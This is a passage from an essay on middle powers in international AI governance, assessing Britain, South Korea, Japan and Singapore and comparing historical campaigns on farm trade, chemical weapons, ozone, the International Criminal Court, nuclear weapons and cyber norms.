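The argument against calling Britain a catalyst is that governments were already acting on frontier AI. The G7 countries had started the Hiroshima Process in May, and in July the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven leading companies. Some international agreement would probably have emerged without Sunak, but a meeting on catastrophic risk that included China probably would not have, since China is not in the G7 and the United States was restricting the sale of advanced chips to it. Britain was therefore more a catalyst for the meeting than for international action on frontier AI.

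Britain acted as a facilitator as well as a catalyst by hosting the meeting and negotiating the declaration, and it took on some of the manager's work by providing the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. Concentrating these roles in one government sped up the process, but it also made the safety agenda depend heavily on that government's interest.

### South Korea in 2024

South Korea took over an initiative that someone else had started, so it is a natural candidate for facilitator. It qualifies if the coalition grew because of Korean efforts.

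The Seoul summit was less successful at holding rivals together than the previous summit at Bletchley Park. Ten countries and the European Union adopted the leaders' declaration in Seoul. A broader ministerial statement had the support of 27 countries, about as many as at Bletchley Park, but China took part in the discussions without signing it.

The coalition grew more among companies. Sixteen signed the summit's safety commitments, including Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates. South Korea also added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the safety agenda, which gave countries without frontier companies more reason to take part. The drawback of a broader agenda is that later hosts can choose the parts they like, as Paris and New Delhi did.

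South Korea's contribution to this is hard to judge because Britain co-hosted the summit and had good reason to want it to succeed. South Korea can fairly be called a junior facilitator. Its summit on military AI that September, which continued work begun by the Netherlands, is a clearer example because Korea chaired it out of its own interest in the subject.

### Japan and the Hiroshima Process

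Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed to Japan's Hiroshima Process at their summit in May 2023. In late October, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, they adopted guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organizations developing the most advanced AI systems. The code asks developers to identify and reduce risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, protect model weights, and help users recognize AI-generated content.

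In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group for countries outside the G7 that supported the Hiroshima AI Process, and about 50 countries and regions joined at the start. This is good evidence of facilitation, because the G7 has a fixed membership and would not have gained these supporters unless someone had recruited them. However, joining required little of most members, because the process's code of conduct applies to AI developers and most of these countries have none that it would cover.

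The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, became the manager. It designed a questionnaire for companies to report how they follow the code, and published the first round of answers in 2025. Summit initiatives usually fade, but Japan avoided this by handing its initiative to an organization with a permanent staff. The questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, but participation is voluntary and companies describe their own practices.

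Japan therefore did more than Britain to make its initiative outlast its time as chair, though Britain drew far more attention. Unlike the Bletchley Park summit, the Hiroshima Process does not include China, which belongs to neither the G7 nor the Friends Group. Its code therefore has the least influence on the developers of the strongest models outside the United States.

### Who does the manager's work?

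The manager role attracts the least publicity of the three and is the hardest to fill. Its results may come years after the minister who funded the work has left office.

Singapore has done a lot of this kind of work, more as a facilitator among scientists than as a manager among states. It turned an existing research center into a safety institute in 2024, led a joint exercise with other institutes to test models in several languages, and in 2025 convened researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting Singapore Consensus gave researchers from rival countries something technical to agree on, which was a sensible choice of niche. But it did not create an institution, and no other government's policy depends on it.

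Singapore is also an awkward case for a theory of middle powers because it is a small state. *Middle Power Leadership and the Evolution of the G20* (Cooper and Mo, 2013), co-written by one of the model's creators, counts "ambitious, skilled, and networked small states" among those squeezing middle powers out of their traditional role. If a city-state can do the manager's work as well as Canada, that work may depend more on good officials than on medium size.

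Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. It became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, with expert centers in Montreal and Paris and a secretariat at the OECD. Canada acted as a catalyst by proposing the panel and partly as a manager by supporting the Montreal center. In 2024, the members merged the partnership with the OECD's own AI work. The merger could count as a success because the work continued, or as a failure because the partnership could not continue independently. By then, a newer series of summits had overtaken the partnership as the main forum.

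RUSI's *Collaborative AI Governance* argues that Canada and Britain are well placed to lead a coalition of "middle economies" in setting AI standards. Canada has a safety institute, founded in 2024, and a long research tradition. However, being well placed to lead does not meet the tests above, which require actual leadership.

Some of the work has had no manager. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks, but the governments that welcomed the promise did not assign any institution to check whether the companies kept it. The summits began without a permanent secretariat, so each host could set a new agenda and had no duty to follow up on the previous one. This partly explains how the series drifted away from safety without any government having to argue that safety no longer mattered.

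Britain has lately shown more interest in the role of manager. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April 2026 that other countries wanted to learn from the British institute after it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Britain planned to publish best practice on evaluating models at the institutes' meeting in July, which would be a manager's work if other institutes used it.

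### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a new attempt at the catalyst's role. Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027, and Burnham wants it to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

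- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and Britain is offering the institute's expertise to other countries.

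Burnham did not claim to have invented these principles. In the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister disclaims any "monopoly on the wisdom" and speaks of Britain's "convening role". Byrne points out that a parliamentary report had recommended many of the same ideas two weeks earlier. Burnham also said people in the AI labs had told him intervention was needed. Britain can still qualify as a catalyst, because a catalyst has to trigger action but need not have had the idea first. However, this history makes the four principles weak evidence of intellectual leadership. The first describes an unsolved technical problem more than a rule a company could follow. The standards will be a better test of Evans's condition of creativity.

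The biggest doubt is about opportunity, because it is harder to get twenty governments to act on a warning than after a collapse. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on an analysis by Politico, says that Burnham hopes to copy Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the crash of 2008. The leaders Brown brought together had just seen their banks fail, whereas Burnham has a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, a prospect the institute itself calls highly uncertain.

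The United States may also refuse. A White House official said in September that Washington would press G20 members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The guardrails as announced do not require a new body, perhaps deliberately, though the third, on independent checks, comes closest. Burnham told MPs that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", most of which are American, so the US government would have to at least tolerate the arrangement.

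The G20 has some advantages as a forum. Cooper and Mo argued that middle powers, especially Canada, Australia and South Korea, had been a main driving force behind its rise, while larger powers were ambivalent and many seemed to prefer smaller groups. The G20 also includes China, unlike the G7.

Britain would bring more capacity to this role than most countries. Its institute is well regarded, and the government has budgeted another £500 million for a package that includes frontier AI testing, cyber defenses, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. But a G20 presidency lasts only one year, and Evans's point about stamina applies to whoever holds the office next.

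Britain's credibility as an honest broker is mixed. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain in that role. However, Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. The British government gave its own reasons, but most observers must have noticed that the United States had also declined. In his first speech at the United Nations, in September 2026, Burnham announced both an AI defense partnership with the United States and a push for global rules. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) notes that President Trump rejects that push. His opposition helps Britain's case, because it is hard to accuse Burnham of acting on Trump's behalf when he promotes a proposal that Trump opposes.

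Britain does worse at doing what it asks of others. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. There is a case for this order, since a British law would reach only part of a global industry, but a government that asks others to let experts into their labs could begin with Google DeepMind in London. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that struggles to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Burnham has admitted that he at first needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister.

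So far, Burnham has made an announcement, and no other government has had to decide anything. The Compact will count as catalysis if it leads other G20 members to adopt standards they would not otherwise have adopted. Britain needs to start again three years after Bletchley Park, which is a sign that nobody managed the first initiative well enough.

### Is the model circular?

Evans's complaint that the behavioral definition is circular has a longer history in the academic literature. Adam Chapnick pointed out in 1999 that, under this definition, middle powers "are those that practice middle power internationalism", while middle power internationalism is whatever middle powers practice. If a scholar classifies India as a middle power because it hosted an AI summit, then explaining the summit by India's status as a middle power is true by definition and adds no information.

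The problem is worse outside the West because the model's list of typical middle-power behavior came from studying Australia and Canada. A scholar who applies the list unchanged to India or Brazil may exclude them because they don't behave enough like Australia. Adding new kinds of behavior to include them makes the concept so broad that it covers almost any country.

Efstathopoulos replies that the model is still usable if scholars look for influence and results as well as activity. A middle power's support for multilateralism should make the resulting institution more legitimate or effective. A coalition it builds should be one that would not have formed without it. Its leadership should sometimes succeed even when major powers oppose it. Efstathopoulos applies these standards to Brazil and South Africa, two countries with large ambitions, and sees substantial limits on what they have achieved.

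The test of indispensability is a real improvement, but only some of the AI cases pass it. Britain arguably passes for 2023, at least for bringing China in. Japan passes for the Friends Group, and South Korea probably fails. None of the three had to overcome American opposition, because the US government of the day supported all of their initiatives. The Manchester Compact would be the first clear test of whether a middle power can do that.

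The reply, however, makes the argument circular in a different way. If a state must be effective to count as a middle power, then "middle powers are effective" is true by definition. A country whose initiative fails would drop out of the category, leaving the theory with no failures to explain. Efstathopoulos also softens the standard by allowing that leadership can count without securing the preferred outcome if it raises the country's moral status or prestige, which almost any summit host could claim.

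It is better to define middle powers by their means and credibility, and then ask separately whether they acted as catalysts, facilitators or managers and whether it made a difference. Efstathopoulos's standards work well for that second step. On this approach, Britain could try to be a catalyst and fail, and still be a middle power.

Higgott (2026), one of the model's creators, now writes in a policy brief that its picture of middle powers as good international citizens "was always overstated and is now outdated". Higgott argues that they were never as internationalist as the model suggested, and that many other states also look for compromise. Cooper and Mo (2013) similarly described the idea as prone to "nostalgic mythology". The three roles still largely apply despite this criticism, because a country can start, build or run an initiative for selfish reasons.

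### Can middle powers act together?

The term "middle power" became popular again in January 2026, when Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". Supporters of cooperation on AI among middle powers have since argued with skeptics who think these countries can't cooperate.

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) is optimistic. It argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need for cooperation and that Britain should help advance it. Kendall had already named France, Germany and Canada as partners. This group can organize around the British institute's tests of frontier models, because few governments can run such tests themselves and many want the results.

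An earlier report from the same institution was much more pessimistic about global agreement. In March, Chatham House (2026) judged that the political economy of AI makes coordination "close to impossible" because the United States and China put national advantage first and middle powers are struggling to close a widening gap in capacity. It advised states and companies to prepare for a crisis that might break the deadlock. The two positions are compatible if a smaller group can cooperate while the great powers do not, which skeptics doubt.

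In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, Gideon Rachman objects that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent on the great powers and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He was writing after a November meeting of the American, Chinese and Russian presidents in Shenzhen, which he found both inconsequential and chilling. In *Middle Powers In The Fourth Industrial Era* (2026), the Indian politician Manish Tewari adds a reason why the older cases may mislead. The liberal order gave middle powers some attention and a part in setting norms in exchange for military and diplomatic support. On this view, their influence depended partly on the great powers valuing that support, and a great power that no longer values it can withdraw what it gave in return.

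Recent events give the skeptics some support. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to models, had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. France at first opposed joining, and the EU signed only in late June. Brookings concludes that middle powers still join frameworks convened in Washington by default when they have not built their own, even as they rapidly grow more suspicious of the United States. Other governments are working on their individual positions. The Bennett School (2026) cites Vietnam, which hopes to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from one to eight percent in ten years. That might give Vietnam some bargaining power, but it would not create a coalition.

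Cooper and Higgott, who helped create the model, disagree on whether a weaker American-led order helps or hurts middle powers. Cooper and Mo thought in 2013 that declining American dominance made it much harder for middle powers to do anything beyond mediating. During the 1990s, middle powers could support the United States on security and still organize against it on land mines or child soldiers, because the international system was stable. Higgott now thinks the looser order gives them more room. Australia, Japan and South Korea, for example, build economic ties with China while relying on the United States for security. Higgott calls this hedging and finds that it is becoming a deliberate strategy.

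Both views could be right about different roles. Hedging, as Higgott describes it, produces fluid coalitions without permanent institutions. A country that wants to keep its options open can start an initiative or host a meeting, then move on if the great powers object. It has much less reason to pay for the secretariat that AI governance has lacked, because a secretariat would tie it to one set of rules for years.

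## What middle powers achieved in trade, chemical weapons, ozone and international justice

AI diplomacy is too recent to show whether middle powers can change how others behave. Older campaigns are better evidence because most of their results are known. The table compares five of them and the effort to set norms for states in cyberspace, which is the closest digital case.

| Case | What the middle powers had | Whose conduct had to change | Did the great powers join? | Result |
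|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm trade, 1986–1993 | About a fifth of world farm exports, and the power to block a consensus | Governments that subsidized their farmers, above all in the United States and Europe | Yes, on terms they mostly settled between themselves | The first broad limits on farm subsidies, with modest cuts |
| Chemical weapons, 1985–1997 | Export controls, drafting skill and the trust of both sides | Armies, and companies that sold the ingredients | Yes | A nearly universal ban and the destruction of all declared stockpiles |
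| Ozone, 1978–1992 | Early bans at home and a draft of international limits | A few chemical companies and their customers | Yes, and the United States led from 1986 | An end to almost all production of the harmful chemicals |
| International Criminal Court, 1994–2002 | Votes, the chair of the negotiations and allied campaign groups | Political and military leaders | Britain and France did, but not the United States, China or Russia | A working court that the United States is trying to dismantle |
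| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Votes and moral standing | Nine nuclear-armed states | No | A treaty in force that has not removed a single warhead |
| Cyber norms, since 2004 | Expertise and places to meet | Governments that hack one another | They endorsed the norms but are not bound by them | Eleven voluntary norms, which states often break |

### Farm trade

In the early 1980s the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, paid its farmers so well that they produced far more than Europeans could eat, and it subsidized exports of the surplus. Cooper (1992), in *Like-Minded Nations and Contrasting Diplomatic Styles*, reports that the Community's farm exports grew by 156 percent in six years, to $27 billion in 1982. The United States responded with its own export subsidies. Australia and Canada, which had supported the trading rules that the Community and the United States were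 now ignoring, lost sales to both.

Australia responded by convening a meeting of 14 smaller farm exporters, including itself, in Cairns, Queensland, in August 1986, just before the Uruguay Round of world trade talks began. Australia acted as both catalyst and manager of the resulting Cairns Group. Its officials planned the meeting, led the drafting of the declaration and supplied a secretariat, and its government economists had already published estimates of what European farm policy cost. Australia also staged the meeting for effect, seating the American and European observers so prominently that the head of the European delegation compared the experience to being in the dock.

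The members agreed on little besides subsidies. Canada sent a junior minister to Cairns and, in Cooper's account, kept its distance from the group's more ambitious proposals. *Sowing the Seeds of Leadership*, a study of Brazil's trade diplomacy, finds that Brazil worked against the farm negotiations in their early phases even though it was an original member of the group. Australia had to work hard to keep Brazil in contact with the others.

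The group's market share, which Paul Morris, an Australian agriculture official, put at about 20 percent of world farm exports in 1999, gave it some weight. Its power to block agreement was probably more useful, because the talks worked by consensus. In December 1988, Latin American members refused to approve deals on other subjects until there was one on agriculture. This gave countries that wanted new rules on services or patents a reason to settle agriculture too.

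Paarlberg's *Agricultural Policy Reform and the Uruguay Round* (1997) gives the best reasons to doubt that this achieved much. The talks deadlocked over farming in 1988 and again in 1990, and recovered only when the United States and the European Union reached the Blair House agreements in 1992 and 1993. The European Union had by then decided to cut its guaranteed cereal prices by 29 percent, partly because the United States had threatened sanctions in a separate dispute. The big American reform came in 1996, after party control of Congress and grain prices had changed. Paarlberg concludes that the Round contributed little to the European reforms and almost nothing to the American ones.

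That is stronger evidence about the Round than about the Cairns Group, which aimed partly to bring farm trade under international rules. The group succeeded, though the rules were fairly gentle. According to FAO, the UN's food agency, a country that imported hardly any of a product had to allow imports equal to 3 percent of domestic consumption, rising to 5 percent. The group deserves credit for keeping farming on the agenda, but much less for the terms. In *Middle Power Leadership and Coalition Building*, Higgott and Cooper (1990), two of the scholars who made the group famous, said their study was needed to correct work that ignored it, "even at the risk of overstating" its role.

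### Chemical weapons

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and made them partly from ingredients bought from Western companies. Most of these ingredients also have peaceful uses, for instance in pesticides and plastics, so a seller could claim not to have known what they were for. In 1985 Australia brought together 15 countries to coordinate their export controls, because a buyer refused by one country could go to another. The Australia Group, as it became known, has no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Its members agree on lists of sensitive chemicals and equipment, and each enforces the lists under its own law. The group now has more than 40 members and still meets under an Australian chair.

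The Australia Group was good niche diplomacy because its members controlled much of the supply of the relevant chemicals, its task was narrow, and Australia could run it with a small staff. But export controls only make weapons harder to get, and countries outside the group resented it as a cartel of rich countries.

Negotiators in Geneva had spent years discussing a treaty to ban chemical weapons worldwide. Australia hosted a conference of governments and chemical companies in Canberra in 1989, and in March 1992 it presented a complete draft treaty that proposed compromises on the points still in dispute. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention that September under a German chair. The convention bans the weapons, requires states to destroy existing stocks and lets international inspectors visit chemical plants.

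Chemical companies accepted inspections partly because they had little to lose. They made their money from ordinary chemicals, and a link with poison gas was bad for business. The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so companies wanted their governments to join.

Evans, Australia's foreign minister at the time, says the United States acknowledged needing someone to take the lead who "wouldn't frighten the horses". This made Australia useful, but it also makes Australia's success weak evidence of independent influence. The two countries with by far the largest stockpiles, the United States and the Soviet Union, had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of them. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped an American demand to keep a small reserve until every state capable of making the weapons had joined. Australia's draft helped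 states that already wanted a ban to finish one. It probably saved time, and might have saved the treaty if support for a ban had later weakened.

Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles. But Syria used chemical weapons even after it joined.

### Ozone: from spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

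Of these cases, ozone most resembles AI, because protecting the ozone layer mostly required a few companies to change their conduct. They made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap, stable and nonflammable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. The largest producer, the American company DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. Most of the rest came from other American companies and from European ones such as ICI in Britain.

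In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. Nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so everyone had reason to worry, including people in countries that made no CFCs.

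Sweden, the United States, Canada and Norway restricted CFCs in most spray cans in the late 1970s. Spray cans were an easy place to start because a pump or another gas works about as well. In 1983 the Nordic countries proposed international limits. Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland then worked with the United States as the Toronto Group.

The Toronto Group and the European Community each proposed CFC controls that they had already adopted themselves. The Toronto Group wanted other countries to stop using CFCs in spray cans. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, but European companies had so much spare capacity that they could have increased production for years under it. Neither side gave way. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs, so the middle powers' campaign failed to secure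 the controls it had proposed.

Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. This "ozone hole" alarmed the public. In September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

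The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances had ratified it. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a norm needs the support of critical states, and the negotiators wrote that condition into the treaty.

Governments then tightened the limits faster than almost anyone had expected. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

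### Why the chemical companies changed their minds

DuPont had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they were harmful. It looked for substitutes but cut back the search around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The possible substitutes would have cost more than CFCs, and no customer would pay extra for a refrigerator that worked the same. DuPont therefore had no substitute partly because of the lack of rules. In 1986 it said it could have alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

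By then American producers expected regulation at home. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency to make it act, and a settlement committed the agency to a decision in 1987. The companies would have preferred no rules at all, but a treaty that bound everyone became the best outcome they could realistically get. The worst outcome for them was American rules that left ICI and the other European producers free to take their customers. In September 1986 an alliance of American producers and users of CFCs announced that it would accept international limits on growth.

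When DuPont came to support the treaty, it had promising substitutes for CFCs but was not producing them on a large scale. The popular account that it supported the treaty because it already had a patented substitute to sell therefore overstates its foresight. The company also resisted deep cuts for some time. Early in March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic reductions. Within weeks a large scientific panel reported that ozone had thinned over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Profit can explain why the company preferred a treaty to American rules alone, but the timing of its decision to stop production suggests that the evidence also mattered. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, which made the decision easier.

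The Montreal Protocol used trade measures to discourage countries from staying out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from nonmembers, and later products that contained them. A country that hoped to profit by making cheap CFC refrigerators for export would have found few places to sell them. Holdouts lost more as more countries joined. These measures were stronger than the social pressure in Finnemore and Sikkink's account of a norm cascade, because they worked even on governments that did not care what others thought of them.

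Pressure alone would have been unfair to poorer countries, which had done little to cause the problem and wanted refrigerators too. The Protocol gave them ten more years to comply. In 1990 richer countries agreed to a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change, and China and India joined the Protocol soon afterwards. Every country is now a member. CFC production has almost ended, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

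Some of the most successful substitutes, called HFCs, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to amend the Protocol in 2016 to reduce them as well.

### How much credit the middle powers deserve for ozone

The Nordic countries and Canada can fairly be called catalysts. They acted at home before the science was settled, and they proposed a text when most governments had no policy on ozone. Canada also did some of the work of a manager, since it hosted the 1987 conference and the fund's secretariat is in Montreal.

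Yet the Toronto Group could not get limits in 1985 even with the United States on its side. Most of what changed by 1987 was outside the middle powers' control: the ozone hole, the American lawsuit, the US government's new push for deep cuts, and threats of trade restrictions from members of Congress. The UN Environment Programme and its Egyptian director, Mostafa Tolba, also did much to bring the sides together.

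Efstathopoulos asks whether a result would have happened without the middle power. A ban on CFCs would probably have come anyway, because scientists would have detected the ozone hole whatever Sweden did. But it would probably have come later, since in 1985 there would have been no convention to add limits to and no group of governments already familiar with the subject. Even a few years' delay would have done real damage, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The middle powers can fairly claim to have sped up a change that the United States and its chemical industry made possible.

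### The International Criminal Court

The campaign for a permanent court to try war crimes and genocide is a better test of whether middle powers can win against opposition. A group of like-minded states, chaired by Canada, had grown to about 60 members by the final conference in Rome in 1998. They wanted a prosecutor who could open cases without the permission of the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. The Canadian diplomat Philippe Kirsch chaired the main negotiations, and hundreds of campaign groups supplied legal advice and publicity. The conference adopted the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, by 120 votes to 7, with the United States and China voting against.

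This meets Efstathopoulos's hardest standard, success against the wishes of major powers. The group's leverage came from its numbers in a conference that could vote and its willingness to proceed without the United States. It controlled no supply of anything it could withhold.

The court also has jurisdiction over people from countries that never joined, if their alleged crimes took place on a member's territory. American soldiers could therefore be investigated for their conduct in Afghanistan, which is a member, even though the United States is not. But the court depends on its members to arrest suspects, and some have declined to do so.

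The International Criminal Court's reach has made it a target of the US government. ABC News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026) reports that in July the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign to dismantle the threat he says the court poses to American sovereignty, and promised to press its 125 members to leave. On July 23 an American official asked Chad to reconsider its membership, and four days later Chad said it would leave. In September President Trump called on all members to withdraw (Anderson, 2026, *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up*). In October the US imposed sweeping new sanctions, and Rubio promised to take the court apart "piece by piece" (AFP, 2026, *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions*). Because of the sanctions and American limits on visas, the members moved their annual meeting, planned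 for New York, to The Hague and cut it from 11 days to 8 (Jimenez Martinez, 2026, *Governing Under Siege*).

So far the damage to membership is small. Five countries have announced their departure within a year, and three of them, Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, have military governments that complained of selective justice and had their own reasons to avoid a war crimes court. Iva Vukušić, a researcher at Utrecht University, asked the question that matters more to the court's founders: "Are they willing to defend it if it costs them something real?" The middle powers sacrificed rather little to win the vote in 1998 and may have to sacrifice much more to keep the court open.

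### The nuclear weapons ban

Supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons followed the example of the landmine treaty, the best-known success of middle-power diplomacy, and negotiated without the nuclear-armed states. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. In 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021.

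No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, and neither has any member of NATO, whose defense relies on American nuclear weapons. Norway, which had hosted the first conference, stayed away from the negotiations after a change of government. The Netherlands took part and cast the only vote against the treaty. Evans thinks a middle power can ally with a great power without losing its credibility, but here such alliances clearly kept some of the treaty's most natural supporters from joining.

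The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on December 4, 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that members agreed by consensus on a declaration and nine decisions, including a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. They put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The conference had opened with a warning from UN Secretary-General António Guterres that nuclear risks are rising (allAfrica, 2026).

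The treaty's members can help victims without anyone's permission, and that help is worthwhile. But the treaty has so far failed to get rid of nuclear weapons. Its defenders say it works by stigmatizing the weapons, which takes a long time, and that some banks and pension funds already refuse to invest in companies that make them. Stigma may eventually work, but this is hard to test because nobody has said how long to wait before concluding that it has failed.

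The older Treaty of Tlatelolco, signed in 1967, had a more modest aim and did better. It keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America and the Caribbean, and Mexico led the campaign for it after the Cuban missile crisis. The states whose conduct mattered most took part in the negotiations. All five recognized nuclear powers later promised to respect the zone, which was much easier for them than giving up their own weapons.

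### Cyber norms

In 2004, a small group of government experts at the United Nations began to discuss rules for hacking. The group later grew to 25 members, including the United States, Russia and China. In 2015, the group agreed on 11 voluntary norms of responsible behavior. One is that states should not damage critical infrastructure that another country's public depends on.

Small Wars Journal's *Bridging the Geopolitical Divide in Cyber Governance* (2025), an essay by a Mexican diplomat, describes three kinds of middle-power influence in this field. Estonia, a target of large cyberattacks in 2007, acted as a norm entrepreneur and helped bring about the 2015 agreement. The Netherlands acted as a broker, for example by launching a commission that proposed further norms and by seeking agreement on narrow subjects such as protecting the internet's core systems. Singapore persuaded the Association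 of Southeast Asian Nations to become the first regional organization to subscribe to the 11 norms. These categories are useful, but the essay mostly covers what the countries did, so it is hard to tell whether the great powers would have agreed to less without Estonia's help.

The norms have not restrained the states that matter most. In December 2015, five months after the experts finished their report, hackers whom Western governments linked to Russia cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The experts' next attempt at agreement failed in 2017 in a dispute over how the law of war, countermeasures and the right of self-defense apply to cyberattacks. Russia then won support for a second UN forum, open to all members, which for a time worked alongside the expert group.

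Still, both forums reaffirmed the 11 norms in 2021, and governments under attack cite them when they accuse others. Governments nearly always deny such attacks instead of defending them, which suggests that the norms carry some weight by Finnemore and Sikkink's test of justification. But denial is easy when the evidence is secret and the attacker can hide behind criminals or a rented server. Cyberattacks are also easier to hide than CFC production, because they require a few dozen skilled people rather than a factory.

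Middle powers have had more success helping one another with training and emergency response, which doesn't depend on anyone else's restraint. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier cyber crises that countries worried about new AI models are stronger when they work together.

### What AI has in common with the successes

Control of supply helped in two different ways. The Australia Group's members could withhold chemicals themselves. In the ozone case the middle powers had little to withhold, but so few companies made CFCs that a change of position by DuPont could alter much of the world market. AI resembles the ozone case in that few companies develop the most capable models. Middle powers also control some of the inputs, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands has restricted their export largely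 in line with American policy, so it has not really tested whether it could use them to get something Washington opposed.

Great-power support is the clearest difference between the treaties that changed behavior and those that mostly changed the law. The United States wanted the chemical weapons and ozone treaties by the time they succeeded, and it now wants the criminal court to fail. Six cases are weak evidence that this support caused the difference, because great powers may simply support the norms that are easiest to follow. The US government backed the Bletchley Park summit on AI in 2023, but it does not now support any new international body for AI. In this respect, the Manchester Compact is closer to the Rome Statute of 1998 than to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, except that the G20 works by consensus, so Britain cannot outvote the United States there.

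AI has no commercial substitute like those that replaced CFCs. Refrigerator buyers did not care which gas kept their food cold, but buyers of a more capable AI model want the capability itself, which is also the source of much of the danger. Systems without goals of their own, such as those LawZero is trying to design, might become a substitute if they turned out to do most of the same work. DuPont did not seriously develop a CFC substitute until it expected rules, which suggests that rules for AI should not wait for a substitute either. AI companies will probably fight rules harder than DuPont did, because CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI.

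Whether an AI norm works without the holdouts depends on the norm. A country that stops its own police from using facial recognition protects its citizens whatever China does, much as Latin America is safer without nuclear weapons. A country can also enforce a rule that companies must test a model before selling it there, although a company may choose not to sell in a small market. A limit on how capable models may become is much more like a ban on CFCs, because one large producer outside it could undo most of the benefit. The Montreal Protocol solved that problem with trade measures and money for poorer countries, and no AI agreement yet has either.

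## Summits, safety institutes and the UN as platforms for norms

People who want to spread norms for AI have to work mainly through summits, government institutes that test AI models, an international scientific report, and a panel and a forum at the United Nations. These arrangements are much looser than those of the Montreal Protocol, which has a permanent secretariat, regular meetings and a committee that deals with countries that miss their targets.

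### How a platform shapes a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish platforms, such as Greenpeace, that campaigners build for a cause from standing organizations that also do other work. A purpose-built group can promote exactly the norm its founders want, but it has to find its own audience. A standing organization already has members, money and staff, and these affect which norms it promotes.

The World Bank is one of their examples. Many of its staff are economists, who resisted norms about fighting poverty and meeting basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. The projects failed a test that economists learn in their training, so the norms could meet resistance even from staff who wanted to help the poor. At the International Labour Organization, the seats held by employers and unions matter more, and affect both which norms it promotes and how.

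Experts inside government can also advance a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink cite a study of the Mediterranean cleanup, which found that ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies for the work and staff them with like-minded ecologists.

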